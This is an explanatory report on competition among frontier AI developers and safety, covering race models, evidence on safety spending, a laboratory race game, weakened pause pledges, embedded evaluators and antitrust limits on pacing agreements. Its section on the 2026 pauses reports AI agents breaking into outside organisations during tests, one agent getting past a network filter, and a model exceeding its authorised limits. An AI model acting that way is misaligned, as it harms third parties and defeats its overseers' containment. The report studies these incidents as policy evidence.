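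Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only *L* years after it develops them. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement then has *L* years to build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a hazard rate of 0.15, breaking the arrangement is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*), which is more than the value of pacing, 5, if *L* is over about 1.8 years. Revealing progress earlier could therefore keep the arrangement going, but the firms would race however open they were if the hazard rate were below 0.1.

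The model leaves out most of the damage a disaster would do, because firms lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted society's losses. In the low-risk case, both firms prefer racing even though the public might not. The model also assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so it covers whether they wait for safety research but not how much of it they fund.

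### How much of the incentive comes from rivalry?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (November 2026) breaks down the incentive to race and quantifies each part. Gan models three AI companies, or labs, during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs choose how much of their computing power to use for research on new capabilities. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

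Each of the three labs weighs what it loses from a month's delay against the fall in danger. In the main calibration, the delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because the rewards come later, and by another 2.5 per cent because the lab becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the other two bear the rest, so it accepts the delay only if the danger falls by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay for a fall of 0.25 per cent, because all three would be delayed equally and would count the whole hazard.

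In the calibration, 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent come from the delay itself, 0.5 from ignoring the hazard to other labs and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

| Three labs | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for beating rivals | 0.33% | 12% |
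| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs finish in 18 months, while the labs under a common rule take 69 months. Racing carries a risk 69 percentage points higher, and removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the gap. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of hazard make each other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs three times as much reduction in danger to make up for any given loss, including a lower chance of winning the prize.

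These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that result. The 7.5 per cent figure follows from that choice. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the labs would accept a delay that reduced the danger by as little as 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest's average share drops to 44 per cent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the labs do not settle at one half, however strong the contest is.

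Gan also raised the share of computing power that every lab must spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. Racing labs responded by raising the share they spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, so the risk fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. This suggests that developers can partly cancel a safety requirement by moving faster. But the model probably exaggerates how far real companies would speed up, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers and could therefore split all their computing power between safety and capability research.

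### Why the models disagree

Higher risk encourages pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger catastrophe doesn't discourage racing. Every player suffers the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving now with waiting. Suppose a firm has a 70 per cent chance of losing 60 whether it or its rival deploys first. Moving now and waiting then both carry an expected loss of 42. If the disaster meant losing 600, both would carry an expected loss of 420, and the better choice would stay the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leading firm that slows down makes the disaster less likely. The models differ on whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk or only changes who causes the disaster.

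Information about rivals increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose only once and so can use it only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps firms keep to a shared pace, because firms that can change speed can also use it to catch cheating and respond. Jensen and colleagues describe another model in which making capabilities public lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers have a pace they both want to keep.

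The models also differ on whether one careful developer can slow the rest. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company convincingly commits to a slower, safer pace, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calibration, when one lab drops to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what they would earn without winning it.

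All these models assume that developers benefit from being first and that they can gain speed or performance by sacrificing safety. Those assumptions are weaker where imitators can soon catch up or customers insist on safe products, and competition may then do less harm or even some good.

### The case against a few developers

Several of these models seem to imply that an industry with few developers is safer. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. By the same formula, a single lab would choose the common rule's pace, because it would have no rivals and would bear all the hazard itself.

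The calculation assumes that a given level of research creates the same total danger however many labs do it. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Both versions leave out what customers gain from competition. In the pricing experiments, sellers without effective competition charged much more, and some customers bought nothing. A single developer of a technology that most businesses needed could harm customers far more in this way.

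Market concentration may also weaken the reasons to be safe. Askell and colleagues note that a company that could keep out all future competitors would probably have less market incentive to develop AI responsibly, though it would still have some. Its customers could not switch to a rival after an accident, or to a more cautious product if its managers underestimated a danger.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites warnings that a company with a decisive lead in AGI could turn economic dominance into political control, even a world dictatorship. None of these models includes that danger. A government that subsidised one developer until its rivals gave up could lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk that the developer abused its position.

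Rules can favour large companies too. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established AI companies and their profits. For example, if safety tests cost every developer $50 million, that would be 0.5 per cent of a year's income for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but half for one that earns $100 million.

Governments may be able to improve safety without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's calibration, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three under a common rule lowers it by 69. The comparison assumes that the rule covers every lab and that all of them comply. It also leaves out foreign developers, who might keep racing even if domestic labs merged or followed a common rule.

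## Is there evidence that competition has reduced developers' safety investment?

The race models predict that rivals will shift time, staff and computing power from safety to speed. Researchers can't test this directly because they don't know how much each developer invests in safety, or how much it would invest with fewer or weaker rivals. Instead, they have partial counts of safety investment, a laboratory game, the companies' own policies and conduct, and studies of other industries where economists could measure competition.

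### No comparable record of safety spending

No frontier developer is known to regularly publish safety spending figures that are comparable across companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* provides data on developers' revenue, funding, staff and computing power, and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates the computing power that five developers use for research and development and for running finished models. The research and development category includes safety research but does not list it separately.

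Even with good accounts, people could disagree about whether a developer had reduced its safety investment. Suppose a developer spends $10 million of a $100 million budget on safety, and three years later spends $50 million of a $1 billion budget. Its safety spending has grown fivefold, but safety's share of the budget has halved. Companies would also have to agree on whether safety spending includes work that mostly protects sales, such as training a chatbot not to insult people, or only work that protects the public, such as training it not to help build weapons.

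Safety staff are also hard to count. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers how many of their technical staff work on safety. Five of the nine companies in the Index answered the institute's survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported more than ten people working on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size.

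Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. But a headcount leaves out computing power, and a hundred researchers with few chips may achieve less than twenty researchers with many.

Another approach is to count publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort the titles of developers' papers and blog posts into safety and other topics, then estimated how the share of safety work changed over time. But competition can distort this measure. If a company writes 20 safety papers and 80 others and publishes them all, the safety share is 20 per cent. If it keeps 60 of the others secret from rivals, the share is 50 per cent, although the company has done the same research.

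One of the few large sums on record comes from OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. In its survey response, OpenAI reported that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within 12 months. The money covers medical research as well as safety, and it doesn't show how much the company spends on testing its own models.

Testing time is closer to what the race models describe, because a developer in a hurry can cut it directly. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. Without the same figure for earlier models, we can't tell whether this is shorter than before.

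### Safety grades

For the Index, seven experts also graded each of the nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. They based the grades on evidence for 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
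| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades measure what companies publish about their safety practices, not how much they invest in safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or assess some important spending, such as what they pay to protect their models from theft. A company that does good work in secret will score badly. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so part of a company's score reflects what the experts think matters most.

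Changes in the grades don't isolate the effect of competition either. Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Both were competing in the same market, so competition alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some of the change may come from two indicators added in the summer edition, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents.

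The Index is also meant to improve the safety practices it measures. The Future of Life Institute hopes that public comparisons will put companies' reputations at stake and counteract the pressure to put profit before safety. If that works, safety practices could improve even as competition becomes fiercer.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a simplified race in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

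In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move advances a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average.

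The player who is ahead at the end gets 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But anyone who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

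Under these rules, a player in a nine-round race can expect the following.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who makes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points |

At the two higher levels, the players do far better if both stay Safe. But a player can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move if the rival never responds. If the rival does respond, both may end up taking large risks for a tie.

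Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting their data, and the data supported neither. People did not play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task were not more likely to play Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later. Unsafe moves were more common there than at the higher levels. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's regressions and discussion agree on this one.)

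The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Players who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 66 per cent. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

Some pairs took more risks throughout, which may explain part of the link with the rival's last move. When the researchers adjusted for this in another analysis, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

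The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data are therefore consistent with players taking risks to catch up, but only in some situations.

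Most importantly, every pair in the experiment raced for the same prize and only the maximum risk varied, so the experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe play. That would require a comparison group with the same moves and risks but a prize that didn't depend on beating anyone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt other people. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the Index.

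### Rules that depend on rivals

Companies' own documents give more direct evidence of how they think about competitors. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI adopted a new version of its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

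OpenAI set conditions on this adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that people outside the company criticized the clause.

Competition explains the clause well, since OpenAI wrote it to avoid keeping burdensome safeguards that a rival has dropped. But there is also a safety argument for it. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may protect few people while blocking many legitimate users.

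This reasoning becomes a problem if every developer follows it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50 per cent. If OpenAI's blocked only 60 per cent, they would still be more protective than the rival's. Whether the clause would allow that drop depends on how strictly OpenAI applied the condition on overall risk, which it would judge for itself. The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its requirements in the future, but isn't evidence that it has done so.

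Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on competitors. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios saw this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

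A company without rivals might also have dropped such a pledge. Promising to pause is easy while dangerous models are years away, but keeping the promise could mean giving up billions in revenue once they are on sale. Companies may also have found that they couldn't measure precisely enough when a model had become too dangerous. But neither reason explains why a pause should depend on having a lead, which only matters to a company with competitors. Anthropic's change is therefore good evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment. It doesn't show that Anthropic cut its safety budget, which could have grown at the same time.

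When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that using AI to speed up its own research could advance its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and as a sign that it won't slow down alone.

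Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in an IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who noted that long lists of risks are common. According to the filing, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June, so a lack of money is unlikely to limit its safety work. If competition is reducing that work, it probably does so through shortages of time, chips and researchers.

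### Shorter tests and departing staff

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time some testers had to check new models from months to days. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company racing to release its next model has an obvious reason to shorten safety testing.

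Better tools could also shorten testing. OpenAI's new framework relies on automated tests that the company can run often, supplemented by closer reviews. If a program can do in a day what once took a team a month, a shorter testing period may be just as thorough. Outsiders could check this by comparing how many serious faults were found after release under the old and new schedules, adjusting for how capable and widely used each model was.

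The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety testing finished after many of its own teams had begun using the model. Early use can speed up research, which is valuable in a race. OpenAI also described a system that monitors what its internal coding agents do, but it may miss problems that outside testers would have found.

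Some of the strongest claims of underinvestment come from former employees. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the promised amount.

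This evidence is unusually specific because it concerns a stated amount and the team meant to receive it. But the dispute could have arisen in a company with no rivals, because managers there would also have to divide chips between research and paying customers. The managers here may also have doubted that the team's research would work. Leike's phrase points to commercial pressure, which overlaps with competition but isn't the same.

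*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and that employees there have since invited him to speak. Kokotajlo describes continuing arguments within AI companies about whether they should stop. People who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is. Those who stay may understate it, because they have jobs and shares to protect.

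Many outside experts share the concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if nobody took further precautions. But the definition they rated already stated that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their answers show how seriously they take that risk but aren't independent evidence that racing has had this effect.

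### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, some developers delayed work while their rivals continued. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

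Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised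 limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the claim that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI held back even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the following week.

A company could have selfish reasons for such a pause. If its agent breaks into other organisations, the company can face most of the resulting lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Mills quotes some people who think financial incentives in AI will always favour speed and others who expect civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. The pauses fit the second view for harms that are visible and easy to trace. They are weaker evidence about spending to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, because each pause followed an incident.

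Competition may still have kept the pauses short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. But two weeks may also have been enough to fix what had gone wrong. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI planned to fix and whether it had finished before resuming training.

Some delays weren't the companies' choice. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June. Such a delay is a government's decision and shouldn't count as a developer's investment in safety.

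### Garages, hospitals and airlines

Economists can study competition more easily in industries with many local markets, because some firms have several rivals nearby and others have none. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed more of their customers' cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car failed.

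A driver wants the car to pass its emissions test, and other people breathe most of the pollution. A strict garage therefore loses business. The study compares garages in different places, so other local differences may affect its results, but the lost customers suggest how competition could push garages to be lenient.

Competition between English hospitals had the opposite effect. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied a 2006 reform that gave patients more choice of hospital. The health service paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they couldn't compete on price. After the reform, death rates fell more in areas where patients had more hospitals to choose from, and the hospitals there did not spend more.

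One of the study's measures was deaths after heart attacks, which the researchers treated as a sign of a hospital's general quality. People having a heart attack don't compare hospitals, but a hospital that improves its management to attract patients for planned operations may also treat emergencies better.

An earlier English reform shows that hospital competition doesn't always help. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts and could negotiate on price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that waiting times fell in competitive areas but deaths after heart attacks rose. Buyers could see waiting times, but death rates weren't public. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits by sacrificing aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

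The airline evidence is less direct. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. US accident rates continued to fall after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, even though competition can reduce profits and so might be expected to make flying more dangerous. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they do hear about crashes, which may give airlines a reason to invest in safety. Technology was also improving and government safety inspections continued, so the trend doesn't show that competition itself was harmless.

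These differences arise partly because customers notice some safety failures more easily than others and don't always bear the harm themselves. A business soon notices if a model deletes its files. Safeguards against misuse, however, largely protect other people. A customer who finds one model too quick to refuse requests can switch to a more lenient one, and any resulting cyberattack may hit somebody else.

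Customers can observe even less of what developers do before release, such as how they test models that only their own staff use. Hospitals in the 1990s let quality fall where buyers didn't monitor it, and developers face a similar temptation. But AI has a handful of leading developers in one worldwide market, so researchers can't compare areas with many rivals to areas with few, as they did with hospitals. They could instead record how long every pre-release test lasts and check whether tests become shorter when a rival is about to launch.

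## Can rival developers cooperate on safety?

A developer that fears losing ground if it slows down alone may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too. Rivals can also cooperate on safety without slowing down. For example, two companies can warn each other about a security flaw and still compete as hard as before, while an agreement to hold back their next models would reduce competition between them. So far, most cooperation between developers has been of the kind that limits competition least.

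### Sharing findings and testing rivals' models

A flaw in one company's safeguards often exists in its rivals' too, so developers can learn from each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a report on what had gone wrong. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report from September that the three companies had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks. The report mentions no agreement.

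In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

A rival's tests are useful because a company that trains a model and also writes its tests can overlook the same problem in both. The models in this exercise were already on sale, so testing them couldn't have prevented a dangerous release. Government testers sometimes get earlier access. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that a US Commerce Department institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release.

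### Common standards

A common standard restrains developers more, because it can delay a product. Holland & Knight, a law firm, gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate. Under a shared rule, its developer could not train it further or release it without first showing that it met agreed standards for alignment, which means doing what its developers intend.

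The broadest joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding".

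According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded that way by commissioning one narrow audit or by opening most of its records.

Standards can also limit safety if companies do no more than they require. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI developers that agreed not to adopt a costly safeguard could face a similar charge.

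### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
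3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access at his company.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval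 to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessors can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

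Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow remits, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

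Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. On these terms he is right, because an employee can come across a problem by chance, while an assessor with a fixed question and a list of contacts will mostly find what the question covers.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes independence a problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. But an AI company can still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator it dislikes, while a bank has no such power over a government supervisor. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

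### Agreeing on a pace

Employees of the developers had asked for ways to control the speed of progress before Amodei did. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them, and says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace.

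The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain how people with different views could sign it. The signatures show wide support for having the means to slow down, but not for using them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools won't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like developers to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

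Amodei went further in September and said that developers must slow down. He argued that extra time would have been of little use to researchers in 2023, because they could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

Rivals of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei supported his call for a slowdown to different degrees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address an important danger, which is that AI systems can cause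 harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a joint slowdown. He argued that developers already need safe products to keep their customers. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk are not customers.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed what a law might contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei also described how good practices can spread without an agreement. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead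 by example also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

### Measuring and checking a limit

Developers need a common measure to keep to a common limit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a test text, so a lower figure means better predictions.

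OpenAI measured how well its models predict part of its own computer code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematics problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent.

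OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that none will cross until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. No other developer was reported to have accepted the idea, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the limit is not in force.

Perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Developers use different test data, so their figures aren't comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges both problems, which is why he wants to combine several measures.

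Developers can't rely on one another's promises without a way to check them. Evaluators embedded at each company could help because they can see information that the company won't show its rivals. METR, for example, might confirm that Anthropic had kept to a limit on computing power without telling OpenAI how Anthropic trains its models. The developers would still need to agree on the limit, give evaluators enough access to check it, and decide what happens to a company that breaks it.

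### When is an agreement illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement did nothing else, even a good safety argument would probably not make it legal. An agreement to do safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

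The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said they had to limit competition because it makes them careless.

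Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He thinks the law protects such agreements under a doctrine that allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with any delay as a by-product. By that logic, a rule that no model goes on sale until it passes a shared test would be legally safer than a promise to wait three months.

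Existing antitrust protections cover joint research and shared warnings better than agreements on the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual rather than triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

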